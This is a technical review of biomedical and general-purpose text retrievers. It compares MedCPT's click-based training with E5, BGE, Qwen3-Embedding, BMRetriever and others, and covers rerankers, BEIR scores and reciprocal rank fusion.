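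E5 replaced Contriever's queue of negatives with very large batches. Raising the batch from about 1,000 pairs to 32,000 improved average nDCG@10 on six datasets from 0.458 to 0.516, and on NFCorpus from 0.282 to 0.358. A queue of 130,000 negatives averaged only 0.455. Larger batches are more likely to include negatives close to the match, which may be why they help. E5 also puts "query:" or "passage:" before each text so that the shared encoder can treat the two kinds differently. This matters when a corpus contains paraphrases of the question that would otherwise outrank its answer. The last stage of training used labelled data, including MS MARCO, with seven hard negatives for each question.

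The original BGE models, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, were trained in a similar sequence. In *C-Pack*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained the Chinese models first on 100 million pairs from the web and other public sources, then on 838,465 labelled pairs with one hard negative each. The labelled pairs were less than 1% of the data, but they raised the average retrieval score on a Chinese benchmark from 0.639 to 0.715. Each query in this second stage came with a short instruction describing the task, and removing the instructions lowered the score to 0.706.

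The Chinese training data included scientific literature and cMedQA-v2, a set of medical questions and answers. For the English models, Xiao and colleagues describe 200 million pairs gathered by the same method but do not list the sources, so it is unclear how much medical text those models were trained on.

Qwen3-Embedding, from Alibaba, starts from a much larger network, a language model that generates text and has 0.6, 4 or 8 billion parameters (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Qwen3 Embedding*). The vector for a text is the network's internal state at a marker placed after the last token. Developers can write an instruction in front of the question, for example to ask for clinical trials rather than reviews. The instruction is not added to the passages, so changing it does not require a new index.

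Most of Qwen3 Embedding's training pairs are synthetic. A 32-billion-parameter language model received a document and a description of someone who might search for it, then wrote a query that person might enter, with a set type, length, difficulty and language. This produced about 150 million pairs. A second training stage used about 7 million labelled pairs and 12 million of the better synthetic ones. Zhang and colleagues' labelled datasets include MS MARCO and Multi-CPR, a Chinese search dataset that covers medicine, online shopping and entertainment video. The smallest model averaged 64.3 out of 100 on a multilingual benchmark, compared with 61.2 when trained without the synthetic data.

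The Qwen3 loss also ignores any negative passage whose similarity score exceeds the matching passage's by more than 0.1, on the assumption that such a passage is probably relevant. This should matter for medical search, where many abstracts may answer the same question, although Zhang and colleagues do not test the rule separately.

Larger Qwen3 embedding models retrieve better, but the gains shrink with size. On English retrieval tasks, the 0.6-billion-parameter model averaged 61.8 out of 100, the 4-billion model 68.5 and the 8-billion model 69.4. The largest produces vectors of 4,096 numbers, which would take about 390 gigabytes to store for MedRAG's PubMed abstracts, more than five times as much as Contriever's. *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (2026) extends the family to images, but its models score slightly below text-only Qwen3 models of similar size on text benchmarks.

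### Why results for Contriever do not carry over

Contriever, a 2021 model, was the only general-purpose dense retriever that Xiong and colleagues tested in MedRAG, so their comparison with MedCPT does not cover the general-purpose retrievers of 2026.

Changes to the training pairs and negatives made a large difference even at the same model size. E5's base model and Contriever both start from BERT and have 110 million parameters, and they differ mainly in those pairs and negatives. Before either was trained on labelled data, E5 averaged 0.429 on BEIR and Contriever 0.360.

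The choice of general-purpose model can also reverse a comparison with a biomedical one. *Modular Expert Merging for Biomedical Retrieval* (Khattab, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) reports average nDCG@10 on seven medical search tasks. Contriever scored 0.508, below BM25 at 0.532, while BMRetriever, a biomedical model with 2 billion parameters, scored 0.645. Biomedical training appears to add 0.137 when Contriever is the baseline, but a later general-purpose E5 model with 335 million parameters scored 0.654, slightly more than BMRetriever.

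Newer general-purpose models may also have less to gain from medical data. On the multilingual medical benchmark described in *MMed-Bench-IR* (2026), fine-tuning BGE-M3 on 137,000 rows of medical data raised its score only from 0.347 to 0.369. This is weak evidence about searching PubMed in English, because the benchmark depends heavily on matching texts across languages and the training set was far smaller than the 255 million clicks used to train MedCPT.

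## How MedCPT learns relevance from PubMed clicks

MedCPT learns from real PubMed searches, unlike Contriever, which learns from spans of text. Jin and colleagues had access to the search logs because they work at the National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI), part of the National Library of Medicine. Groups without the logs have trained biomedical retrievers on other material, and comparing those models with MedCPT gives some idea of what the clicks contribute.

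### From search logs to training pairs

PubMed's logs for 2020 to 2022 contained 167 million unique queries and 23 million unique articles. Many people search for an author or a journal, and clicks from those searches are little guide to an article's subject. Jin and colleagues removed these queries with a program called Field Sensor, which left 87 million queries and 17 million articles. They then paired each query with the articles that searchers opened for it, which gave 255 million pairs, about three per query.

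Of the 87 million queries, 79 million are keyword queries, meaning that the query is a single word or appears word for word in every article opened for it. The other 7.7 million queries, such as short sentences, yielded only 18.3 million pairs, so about 93% of the retriever's training pairs come from keyword queries, whose articles BM25 could often have found too. Jin and colleagues trained their reranker only on the 18.3 million harder pairs.

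Keyword pairs can still teach synonyms, because a one-word query counts as a keyword query whichever articles people open, and PubMed adds MeSH synonyms to searches. Someone who types "Lipitor" may open an article that mentions only "atorvastatin", and the pair then links the two names. A two-word query such as "heart attack" does not count as a keyword query if any opened article lacks the phrase. Much of the evidence on multi-word synonyms is therefore probably in the 18.3 million harder pairs, a small part of the retriever's training data.

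Jin and colleagues trained MedCPT on different amounts of data and measured nDCG@10 on four biomedical datasets. The score rose with the logarithm of the number of training pairs, so each doubling added about the same amount. The retriever needed at least 150 million pairs to beat BM25 consistently. The full set of 255 million pairs was all that the current version of PubMed could supply, and doubling it would take three more years of searches at the same rate. Training on the full set took about a month on eight GPUs and cost roughly $15,000.

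### Two encoders and a two-way loss

MedCPT has a query encoder and an article encoder, each with about 110 million parameters, whereas Contriever uses one network for both queries and articles. Separate encoders can learn to process a three-word search differently from a 300-token abstract. Both of MedCPT's encoders start as copies of PubMedBERT, a version of BERT for biomedical text. *PlasRAG*, a paper on a search tool for bacterial DNA, reports that PubMedBERT's vocabulary and training text come entirely from PubMed abstracts.

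The article encoder takes the title, a separator and the abstract as input. Each encoder's vector is the network's output at a marker in front of the text, whereas Contriever averages the outputs at all the tokens. The relevance score is again the inner product of the two vectors.

Training uses batches of 32 pairs, each made up of a query and an article that searchers opened after it. For each query, the paired article is the right answer and the other 31 articles are negatives. The loss also runs in the opposite direction, with each article's own query as the right answer and the other 31 queries as negatives. The table shows a batch of three pairs, with invented scores and click counts. Searchers opened article A after search A, and so on.

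| Search | Clicks | Weight | Score with article A | Score with article B | Score with article C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: statins and atrial fibrillation | 1 | 1/6 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| B: statins and stroke | 3 | 1/3 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| C: inhalers for asthma | 7 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

The query-to-article loss compares scores along a row. For search B, the probability of the right article is e^5 / (e^4 + e^5 + e^1) = 0.72, and the loss is −ln 0.72 = 0.33. The article-to-query loss compares scores down a column. For article B, the probability of the right search is e^5 / (e^2 + e^5 + e^0) = 0.95, and the loss is 0.05. Article A has a higher loss, 0.33, because its vector is also close to search B. This loss therefore penalizes articles that score well for many searches, as broad reviews might.

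Each pair also has a weight that depends on its number of clicks, c:

weight = log2(c + 1) / (sum of log2(c + 1) over the batch)

For three pairs with 1, 3 and 7 clicks, log2(c + 1) is 1, 2 and 3. Dividing by the sum, 6, gives weights of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, so the pair with seven clicks counts only three times as much as the pair with one. A very popular pair can still take a large share of the weight. In a batch of 32, a pair with 1,023 clicks would have 10/41, or 24%, of the weight if the other 31 pairs had one click each.

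The final loss is a weighted sum of the two directions, with a mixing weight of 0.8, probably for the query-to-article direction.

With a batch size of 32, MedCPT has far fewer negatives per query than Contriever or E5 had, and nearly all of them are easy. Jin and colleagues add up the gradients from eight batches before each update, which makes the updates steadier but doesn't give a query any more negatives. When the query is "MAP3K3", 31 more or less random articles will almost never include one on MAP3K7, so training seldom pushes the embeddings of the two genes apart. This may be part of why MedCPT confuses them.

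### What clicks leave out

People mostly click the results a search engine shows first. *You are how (and where) you search*, a study of web tracking data from Germany and Switzerland, found that 51.3% of clicks on Google went to the first result and 15.7% to the second. According to *Artificial intelligence behind the scenes*, 80% of PubMed users' clicks in 2018 were on the first page, although PubMed then sorted results by date.

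PubMed's ranking therefore limits what MedCPT can learn. As *Best Match* explains, PubMed retrieves the articles that match a query, orders them with BM25 and re-sorts the top 500 with a machine-learning model. Users seldom click a relevant article in fortieth place, and they cannot click one that matches neither the query nor the terms PubMed adds to the query. MedCPT probably learns in part to reproduce PubMed's ranking, including some of BM25's weaknesses, although Jin and colleagues do not test this.

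Researchers can correct click data for the position of each result. *SPECTER* (Cohan, Feldman and colleagues, 2020), a paper on representing scientific articles as vectors, evaluates its model partly on clicks from a scholarly search engine. Cohan and colleagues swapped the order of results to measure how many extra clicks each position attracts, then divided the scores by that factor. Jin and colleagues describe no such correction for MedCPT. The logarithm in MedCPT's weights reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. If two equally relevant articles got eight clicks and two clicks because of their positions, their weights would be in the ratio log2(9) to log2(3), or 2 to 1 instead of 4 to 1.

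Searchers also choose before they have read the article. *PubMed Phrases, an open set of coherent phrases for searching biomedical literature* examined 100 phrases that were among the most frequent queries of 2017. Among the top 20 results, articles that contained the exact phrase had a 96.5% higher click rate than articles that did not. Articles with the exact phrase may be more relevant, or searchers may be drawn to their own words. If the second is true, clicks overstate the relevance of exact matches. A click shows only that an article looked interesting, and the logs don't record whether it answered the question or whether its evidence was sound.

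Treating relevant but unclicked articles as negatives probably does the retriever little harm, because a batch of 32 drawn from 17 million articles will rarely contain a second relevant article for the same query. The risk is greater for the reranker, whose negatives come from positions 50 to 200 of the retriever's results.

Outside researchers can study such effects with *TripClick* (2021), a public set of click logs from a medical search engine used almost exclusively by health professionals. It includes a benchmark based on articles in MEDLINE, the main database within PubMed. Training one retriever on the raw clicks and another on position-corrected clicks would show how much the bias matters. Independent experts would have to judge the results, because clicks used as test labels would carry the same bias.

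### Biomedical retrievers trained without PubMed's logs

Cohan and colleagues used citations as evidence that two papers are related. They started from SciBERT, a version of BERT for scientific text, and took 146,000 papers from many fields. Each training example has three parts: a paper, a paper that it cites, and a paper that it doesn't cite. The loss is

loss = max(distance to cited paper − distance to uncited paper + 1, 0)

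If the cited paper is at distance 3 from the query paper and the uncited one is at 3.5, the loss is 0.5. The loss reaches zero when the uncited paper is at least 1 farther away than the cited one. Each query paper has five uncited papers. Three are random, and two are hard negatives, which the query paper does not cite but one of its cited papers does. This gave about 684,000 examples.

SPECTER trains by comparing the titles and abstracts of papers, without any search queries, so it learns which papers belong together but not how a short question relates to an article. It therefore suits a "similar articles" feature better than question answering. But MedCPT's article encoder beat it on a biomedical test of similar articles, even though MedCPT never trained on pairs of articles.

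In *BMRetriever*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2024) avoided private logs by combining public text with synthetic queries. They adapted text-generating language models with 410 million to 7 billion parameters. The first training stage used 10 million pairs, most of them from biomedical papers and textbooks. They used each title as the query for its abstract, and paired two separate passages from any text without a title. The second stage used 1.4 million pairs, including medical questions with answers, patient-doctor conversations, and general search data.

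Xu and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 write queries for given passages, and GPT-4 invent search tasks and examples for them. They kept a synthetic query only if E5 ranked its passage in the top three. Generating the data cost less than $500. These synthetic pairs improved the results more than any other kind of second-stage data.

Balachandran (2024) also used a language model to write training queries for *MedEmbed*. Given clinical notes from PubMed Central, an archive of full-text papers, Llama 3.1 70B wrote keyword searches, full questions, and questions about treatment and follow-up. Each training example pairs a query with a matching response and a wrong one that is close in meaning. According to PromptLayer's *MedEmbed-small-v0.1*, the smallest model starts from BGE-small. Balachandran reports gains of more than 10% over BGE on some tests.

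Khodadad, Astaraki and colleagues (2025) found a smaller gain when they tested MedEmbed on 12 medical retrieval tasks in *Towards Domain Specification of Embedding Models in Medicine*. The base version of MedEmbed averaged an nDCG@10 of 0.39, compared with 0.38 for the BGE model of the same size.

Khodadad and colleagues built their own model, MedTE, by training GTE, a general-purpose retriever, on 2.03 million text pairs from ten sources. The largest group, with 572,300 pairs, matches a PubMed title with the first sentence of its abstract. Others match a hospital patient's main complaint with the history in the same note, a trial's title with its description, or an exam question with the explanation of its answer. On the benchmark's retrieval tasks, MedTE averaged 0.45 and unmodified GTE 0.41. Khodadad and colleagues built the benchmark largely from the same sources as the training set,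 although they removed the test items from training. About 375,000 of the training pairs come from TREC-COVID, NFCorpus and a clinical dataset named CURE, so scores on those datasets would not show how MedTE handles unfamiliar tasks.

To train *BiCA*, Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a query for each of 20,000 PubMed abstracts. They drew hard negatives, which training treats as wrong answers, from the papers each article cites and the papers those cite. SPECTER instead treats a cited paper as a match, which makes sense for finding related papers. BiCA's choice makes sense for finding the paper that answers a question, but it will sometimes penalize a good answer because a trial often cites earlier trials of the same treatment. *BioHiCL* (2026) uses MeSH headings instead of citations as its training signal.

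In 2026, Khattab and colleagues split BMRetriever's second-stage data into real medical pairs, synthetic medical pairs, web searches and general language tasks, and trained a separate expert model on each. GPT-5 wrote extra hard negatives that stay close to the query's wording but don't answer it. The researchers then merged the four experts' weights into one network, so a search takes no more computation than with a single model. In the simplest version, each merged weight is a weighted sum of the experts' weights.

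For each of four starting networks, merging the experts worked better than training one model on all the data. With Mistral, the largest network, the average nDCG@10 on 12 medical and general tasks was 0.671 after merging and 0.648 without it. The experts trained on medical data received the most weight in the merged models.

| Retriever | Starting network | What forms a matching pair | Where negatives come from |
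|---|---|---|---|
| MedCPT | PubMedBERT | A PubMed search and an article that someone opened | Other articles in the batch |
| SPECTER | SciBERT | A paper and a paper it cites | Random papers, and papers cited by its citations |
| BMRetriever | Pythia, Gemma or BioMistral | Titles and abstracts, passages from one text, labelled and synthetic pairs | The batch, plus one passage from E5's top 100 |
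| MedEmbed | BGE (small version) | A synthetic query and its response | Texts close in meaning to the response |
| MedTE | GTE | Parts of one record, questions and answers, labelled searches | The batch, all from one source |
| BiCA | GTE | A synthetic query and its abstract | Papers linked by citation |
| Merged experts | Qwen3, Gemma, Phi-4 or Mistral | BMRetriever's second-stage pairs | The batch, plus E5-selected or GPT-5-written passages |

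### Four reasons MedCPT might beat a general retriever

MedCPT differs from a general-purpose retriever in vocabulary, relevance labels, document format and query style. Any of these could give it an advantage on medical text, and experimental results would differ depending on which one does.

| Possible source of advantage | Result that would confirm it | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
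| Biomedical vocabulary | Trained on the same clicks, an encoder that starts from PubMedBERT beats one that starts from ordinary BERT, mainly on rare terms | Both encoders score the same |
| Searchers' judgements | Clicks beat title-abstract or synthetic pairs when the encoder, articles and number of pairs are the same | The other pairs work as well |
| Document format | MedCPT's lead is large on titles with abstracts and smaller on textbooks, guidelines and clinical notes | The lead is the same for every kind of document |
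| Query style | The lead is large on short searches and smaller when the same need appears as a full question or a patient's story | The lead doesn't depend on the wording |

The existing comparisons change several things at once, so they give only partial answers.

Knowing biomedical vocabulary isn't enough to make a model a good retriever. PubMedBERT scored an nDCG@10 of 0.010 on SciFact before training on clicks, and MedCPT's retriever scored 0.724 afterwards. Khodadad and colleagues compared networks of about the same size on their 12 retrieval tasks. Ordinary BERT averaged 0.08, PubMedBERT 0.13, and GTE, which had contrastive training on general text, 0.41. Training on biomedical text helped, but contrastive training helped far more. These figures don't show whether PubMedBERT is a better starting point than ordinary BERT when both get contrastive training.

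Two other findings suggest that any benefit from vocabulary is modest. *Biomedical Language Models are Robust to Sub-optimal Tokenization* (2023) tested whether a model does better when its tokenizer splits medical terms into their meaningful parts. The model with this tokenizer performed almost the same as a replica of PubMedBERT at recognizing medical terms and linking them to standard concepts. The study did not test passage retrieval. Khodadad and colleagues tried adding ordinary language-model training before contrastive training, which took longer and did not improve the results.

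The evidence on whether a biomedical retriever needs click data comes mainly from BMRetriever, which was trained without PubMed clicks. Xu and colleagues averaged scores across four search datasets and a sentence-similarity test. MedCPT scored 0.544 after training on 255 million click pairs, and the smallest BMRetriever scored 0.540 after training on only about one million of its first-stage pairs. Clicks are evidently not necessary for a competitive biomedical retriever. The comparison doesn't rule out that clicks are better labels, because this BMRetriever is almost four times the size of either MedCPT encoder and its training differed in other ways.

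With full training, the smallest BMRetriever averaged 0.508 on the four search datasets and MedCPT averaged 0.471. About nine-tenths of that gap comes from TREC-COVID, where BMRetriever scored 0.831 and MedCPT 0.697. BMRetriever's training text included LitCovid, a collection of papers on COVID-19. MedCPT was slightly ahead on SciFact and NFCorpus.

Training on documents in the same format as those it searches should help MedCPT more against Contriever than against E5, which also trained on titles and abstracts. Khodadad and colleagues' results suggest that general retrievers already handle abstracts well. Averaged over several kinds of task, GTE's score after training on medical data rose from 0.53 to 0.61 on hospital notes and from 0.72 to 0.81 on clinical trial records, but fell from 0.90 to 0.87 on PubMed text.

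The evidence is stronger for an effect of query style. Xu and colleagues tested retrievers on iCliniq, where the query is a patient's question and the target is a doctor's reply. MedCPT's nDCG@20 was 0.249, while Dragon, a general-purpose retriever listed at 110 million parameters, scored 0.474. On PubMedQA, whose questions are full sentences, MedCPT scored 0.604 and Dragon 0.720. MedCPT was ahead when the query was only the name of a MeSH heading, the style closest to its training searches, and the target was the heading's definition. It ranked the right definition in the top five for 54.2% of queries, compared with 47.0% for Dragon.

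The iCliniq result could be due to the queries or the documents, because a doctor's chatty reply is also unlike a PubMed abstract. Separating these explanations requires changing the queries while keeping the documents fixed. *A Systematic Study of Biomedical Retrieval Pipeline Trade-offs in Performance and Efficiency* (2026) provides exam questions, conversational questions and keyword queries suitable for testing both general and biomedical models this way.

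The example code in NCBI's *MedCPT Query Encoder*, the page from which developers download the model, cuts each query at 64 tokens. The licensing-exam questions in MIRAGE are almost three times as long on average, so a developer who copies the code would discard almost two-thirds of a typical one. These questions usually describe the patient first and ask about the diagnosis or treatment at the end, which the code would cut. Developers can easily raise the limit, but MedCPT would then encode queries far longer than most of those it was trained on.

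## Reranking and rank fusion, and their share in MedCPT's scores

MedCPT's best-known scores come from two models, a retriever that picks candidates from the whole corpus and a reranker that then reorders them. Many RAG systems and comparisons use only the retriever, so those scores do not apply to them.

### What a cross-encoder computes

MedCPT's reranker is a cross-encoder, a network that takes the question and one article as a single text and outputs a relevance score. Like the retriever's two encoders, it starts as a copy of PubMedBERT and has about 110 million parameters. Because the network processes the question and article together, each word of the question can affect the vector for each word of the article. A final layer computes the score from the output vector for the marker at the start of the text.

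A retriever's single vector for an article cannot stress the one detail that a particular question depends on. In *ModernBERT + ColBERT*, Martínez Rivera and Menolascina (2025) give the example of a search for myocardial infarction treatments and a passage in which doctors ruled out that diagnosis. A single vector tends to blur the "ruled out", while a model that compares the two texts word by word can detect it. They do not measure this effect. A cross-encoder could in principle also distinguish MAP3K3 from MAP3K7, but Jin and colleagues describe confusing the two as a fault of MedCPT in general, so the reranker may not reliably correct it.

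Reranking makes search slower. Stuhlmann, Saxer and Fürst (2025), in *Efficient and Reproducible Biomedical Question Answering using Retrieval Augmented Generation*, timed MedCPT's reranker on a server with one GPU. Reranking 100 abstracts per question instead of 20 raised the search time from 0.39 to 1.54 seconds, or about 14 milliseconds per additional abstract. At that rate, scoring MedRAG's 23.9 million PubMed abstracts for a single question would take about four days. A reranker therefore scores only a few dozen candidates from the retriever, so it cannot recover an article that the retriever missed.

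### Training on near misses

Jin and colleagues trained the reranker on the 18.3 million pairs from non-keyword queries, because matching a short keyword to an article that contains it is too easy to teach the model much. For each pair, they drew 31 negatives from positions 50 to 200 of the MedCPT retriever's results for that query. The loss has the same form as the retriever's, with the clicked article as the right answer among 32 options and more weight on pairs with more clicks.

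As in Contriever's training, a model learns most from hard negatives. If the clicked article scores 4 and the 31 negatives are random articles that score −4 each, the loss is 0.01, but if the negatives are closely related to the query and score 2 each, the loss is 1.65. Most of the retriever's own training resembled the case with random negatives.

The paper does not explain why it uses positions 50 to 200. Articles ranked above 50 are presumably more likely to be good answers that nobody clicked, and articles ranked far below 200 are too easy to reject.

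Jin and colleagues also argue that a reranker should train on the kind of candidates it will later reorder, which is why they used their own retriever's results. Martínez Rivera and Menolascina offer some support, since their reranker improved recall@3 by up to 4.2 percentage points but could make results worse unless they fine-tuned it together with its retriever. MedCPT's reranker seems to depend less on which retriever it is used with. When *When Cases Get Rare* tested it on rare case reports, it improved the results of most other retrievers, while a general-purpose reranker worsened nearly all of them.

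### The BEIR scores with and without the reranker

Jin and colleagues tested MedCPT on five BEIR tasks without training on any of them. Besides TREC-COVID and SciFact, the tasks were NFCorpus, whose queries come from a nutrition website; BioASQ, where the goal is to find the PubMed articles that answer a biomedical question; and SciDocs, where the goal is to find the papers that a given paper cites, in fields from medicine to engineering. The table gives nDCG@10. MiniLM is a small general-purpose reranker, and Contriever is the version fine-tuned on web searches.

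| System | BioASQ | TREC-COVID | SciFact | NFCorpus | SciDocs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.465 | 0.656 | 0.665 | 0.325 | 0.158 | 0.454 |
| BM25 + MiniLM | 0.523 | 0.757 | 0.688 | 0.350 | 0.166 | 0.497 |
| Contriever | – | 0.596 | 0.677 | 0.328 | 0.165 | – |
| Contriever + MiniLM | – | 0.701 | 0.692 | 0.344 | 0.171 | – |
| MedCPT retriever alone | 0.332 | 0.697 | 0.724 | 0.340 | 0.123 | 0.443 |
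| MedCPT retriever + reranker | 0.553 | 0.709 | 0.761 | 0.355 | 0.172 | 0.510 |
| PubMedBERT, no contrastive training | – | 0.059 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.004 | – |

The full MedCPT system beats BM25 by 0.056 on average, but its retriever alone scores 0.011 below BM25, so the whole lead depends on the reranker. Much of that lead does not require biomedical training, because BM25 with a general-purpose reranker comes within 0.013 of MedCPT.

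BM25 with MiniLM even wins on TREC-COVID. Jin and colleagues suggest that biased relevance labels may be the reason. This is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because MedCPT's retriever beats plain BM25 on the same labels.

BioASQ accounts for two-thirds of the reranker's total gain. Averaged over the other four tasks, the MedCPT retriever without the reranker scores slightly higher than BM25 keyword search (0.471 vs. 0.451). BioASQ still deserves extra weight because medical RAG systems usually search PubMed for articles that answer a question.

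Jin and colleagues do not say why the retriever does so badly on BioASQ. Reranking raised the score from 0.332 to 0.553, which means that many relevant articles were already among the candidates but ranked too low. A collection the size of PubMed contains many articles that nearly match a question. The retriever was trained mostly on random negatives, so it had little training in ranking these near matches below the right article, whereas the reranker was trained on such cases.

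Comparing MedCPT's retriever with Contriever, both without a reranker, shows what biomedical training adds. MedCPT scores higher on TREC-COVID, NFCorpus and SciFact and lower on SciDocs, which covers many subjects that PubMed users never search for. It averages 0.471 over the four tasks and Contriever averages 0.442, but nearly all of that gap comes from TREC-COVID. On the other three tasks the average difference is 0.006. MedCPT was trained on clicks from 2020 to 2022, when people were searching PubMed for COVID-19 papers, while Contriever's training text predates the pandemic. The timing of the training data may therefore explain as much of MedCPT's lead as the biomedical subject matter does.

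Jin and colleagues point out that MedCPT beats an OpenAI retriever about 500 times its size on TREC-COVID and SciFact, but on SciFact it does so only with its reranker. There, MedCPT scores 0.761 with the reranker and 0.724 without it, while the OpenAI model scores 0.754 with no reranker. On TREC-COVID, MedCPT's retriever alone scores 0.697, against 0.649 for the OpenAI model.

Jin and colleagues present MedCPT as a retriever and a reranker together, so their headline scores describe it fairly. Those scores can mislead when other researchers cite them but test only the retriever. Martínez Rivera and Menolascina state that their MedCPT baseline is retriever-only, although their own system includes a reranker. Their system averaged 44.48% on the MIRAGE questions and MedCPT 44.36%, a gap that MedCPT's reranker might have closed. The retrieval options in Nourbakhsh and colleagues' study are BM25,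 TF-IDF, MedCPT, and BM25 combined with MedCPT, with no reranker. A weak result for "MedCPT" in such a study applies only to its retriever, which averaged 0.443 on BEIR.

### Newer retrievers on the same tasks

In 2026, Khattab and colleagues tested BM25, Contriever, BMRetriever and their merged biomedical retrievers on four of the same five tasks, but they did not test MedCPT. The seven medical tasks in the last column are TREC-COVID, NFCorpus, SciFact and four sets of clinical and public-health questions. Promptriever, like E5, is a general-purpose retriever. None of the systems uses a reranker.

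| Retriever | TREC-COVID | NFCorpus | SciFact | SciDocs | Average of these four | Average of seven medical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.623 | 0.321 | 0.686 | 0.158 | 0.447 | 0.532 |
| Contriever | 0.448 | 0.313 | 0.655 | 0.171 | 0.397 | 0.508 |
| E5 large (335 million parameters) | 0.666 | 0.372 | 0.722 | 0.205 | 0.491 | 0.654 |
| BMRetriever (2 billion) | 0.839 | 0.347 | 0.729 | 0.186 | 0.525 | 0.645 |
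| Promptriever (7 billion) | 0.769 | 0.368 | 0.759 | 0.185 | 0.520 | 0.682 |
| Merged, from Qwen3 (0.6 billion) | 0.762 | 0.346 | 0.688 | 0.191 | 0.497 | 0.636 |
| Merged, from Gemma (2 billion) | 0.759 | 0.379 | 0.728 | 0.205 | 0.518 | 0.648 |
| Merged, from Phi-4 (3.8 billion) | 0.721 | 0.382 | 0.732 | 0.225 | 0.515 | 0.659 |
| Merged, from Mistral (7 billion) | 0.732 | 0.385 | 0.751 | 0.222 | 0.523 | 0.693 |

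In 2023, MedCPT's retriever averaged 0.471 on the four shared tasks, and 0.499 with the reranker. BMRetriever now exceeds both scores without a reranker, although it is many times larger.

Small differences between the two papers mean little. Contriever scores 0.448 on TREC-COVID here and 0.596 in the 2023 table, and BM25 scores 0.623 here and 0.656 there. Software alone can produce such gaps. In *The Fusion Tax*, Chauhan and Agarwal (2026) ran two BM25 implementations on TREC-COVID and got scores of 0.656 and 0.459.

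Khattab and colleagues' own comparisons are safer and show a small advantage for biomedical training. Their best merged model leads Promptriever by 0.011 on the medical tasks, and both have 7 billion parameters. The merged model built from Gemma matches BMRetriever, which was also built from Gemma.

Chauhan and Agarwal measured 0.892 on TREC-COVID for Qwen3-Embedding, a small general-purpose model with 0.6 billion parameters, compared with 0.709 for MedCPT with its reranker. Qwen3-Embedding averages 0.544 over the four shared tasks. It matches MedCPT with its reranker on NFCorpus and scores 0.062 lower on SciFact, so its lead comes mostly from TREC-COVID. Qwen3-Embedding dates from 2025, when years of pandemic research were available as training text.

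Recall@100 also matters to a team that plans to add a reranker, because the reranker can only use what the retriever returns. On the medical tasks, BMRetriever and E5 have similar nDCG@10 (0.645 and 0.654), but E5 has higher recall@100 (0.724 against 0.691), so it would pass more of the relevant passages on to a reranker.

### Reciprocal rank fusion

Rank fusion runs several retrievers on the same question and combines their result lists. Their scores are hard to combine directly because a BM25 score can be 5 or 50, while the similarity of two vectors may never exceed 1.

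Reciprocal rank fusion (RRF) avoids the problem by ignoring the scores and using only the positions:

RRF score = Σ 1 / (60 + rank), summed over the retrievers that returned the passage

| Passage | Rank in BM25 | Rank in dense retriever | RRF score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 40 | 1/61 + 1/100 = 0.0264 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 1/65 + 1/66 = 0.0305 |
| C | 1 | not returned | 1/61 = 0.0164 |
| D | 60 | 60 | 1/120 + 1/120 = 0.0167 |

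Passage B scores highest because both retrievers rank it fairly high, although neither ranks it first. Passage D even scores higher than passage C. The constant 60 makes agreement between the lists count for more than a top position in one of them. With a constant of 0, passage A would score 1.03 and passage B only 0.37.

In *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009) chose 60 as the constant for RRF in a pilot test that fused 30 versions of one search engine. The best single version had a mean average precision of 0.202, a measure that, like nDCG, rewards relevant documents near the top. Fusion scored 0.207 with a constant of 0, 0.215 with 60 and 0.210 with 500, so the exact value hardly matters. Across their pilot tests and four TREC collections, RRF beat the best single system by 4% to 5% on average.

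Reciprocal rank fusion (RRF) did worse than the best single ranking on one collection, TREC 9. That ranking, which a searcher had helped to produce, scored 0.352, and fusing it with the automatic rankings gave 0.283. RRF weighted all the rankings equally, even though one was far better than the others.

### When fusion helps and when a weak member hurts

Chauhan and Agarwal measured how often this happens with current retrievers. They fused BM25 with five dense retrievers on seven BEIR datasets, four of which are also in MedCPT's table. They tried both RRF and a weighted sum of scores. For the weighted sum, they rescaled each retriever's top 100 scores to run from 0 to 1, then added 70% of the dense score to 30% of the BM25 score. The table shows nDCG@10 with BGE-small, a general-purpose retriever with 33 million parameters.

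| Dataset | BM25 | BGE-small | RRF | Weighted scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-COVID | 0.656 | 0.666 | 0.801 | 0.717 |
| NFCorpus | 0.325 | 0.337 | 0.357 | 0.355 |
| SciFact | 0.665 | 0.720 | 0.715 | 0.731 |
| SciDocs | 0.158 | 0.197 | 0.195 | 0.207 |

RRF helped when the two retrievers were about equally good, and the gain was large on TREC-COVID. When the dense retriever was clearly better, RRF scored slightly below it. The same happened on TREC-COVID when the much stronger Qwen3-Embedding replaced BGE-small. Qwen3-Embedding scored 0.892 alone and 0.873 with RRF.

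Two retrievers of similar quality tend to make different mistakes, so a passage that both rank high is probably relevant. When one retriever is much weaker, many of its top results are irrelevant, but RRF scores them as highly as the stronger retriever's top results. On the datasets where the dense retriever clearly led, weighting RRF 70 to 30 in its favour closed 25% to 73% of the gap between RRF and weighted score fusion. The rest of the gap remains because RRF ignores how far a top passage scored ahead of the others.

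Fusion also lowers the scores of some queries, which averages don't show. On TREC-COVID, RRF scored higher than BGE-small alone on 70% of the 50 queries and lower on 26%. Across the seven datasets, RRF made 15% to 33% of queries worse, and the weighted sum made 8% to 21% worse. The weighted sum did worst on queries where only BM25 had put a relevant passage in its top ten, lowering the scores of 87% to 95% of them. These queries made up at most 7% of any dataset, but in medicine they could include searches for an exact gene or drug name, which are one reason to add BM25.

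Chauhan and Agarwal used 17 features, such as query length and the gap between the top two results, to predict which queries would benefit from fusion. The predictions carried over poorly from one dataset to another, and using them to decide when to fuse never beat fusing every query. They advise measuring both retrievers on 200 to 400 labelled queries from the system's own users. If the dense retriever leads by 0.04 or more, they recommend combining weighted scores, with 60% to 70% of the weight on the dense retriever. If the two are about level, they recommend RRF. *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?* (2026) similarly found that, on BRIGHT, adding BM25 scores helped middling dense retrievers and harmed the strongest.

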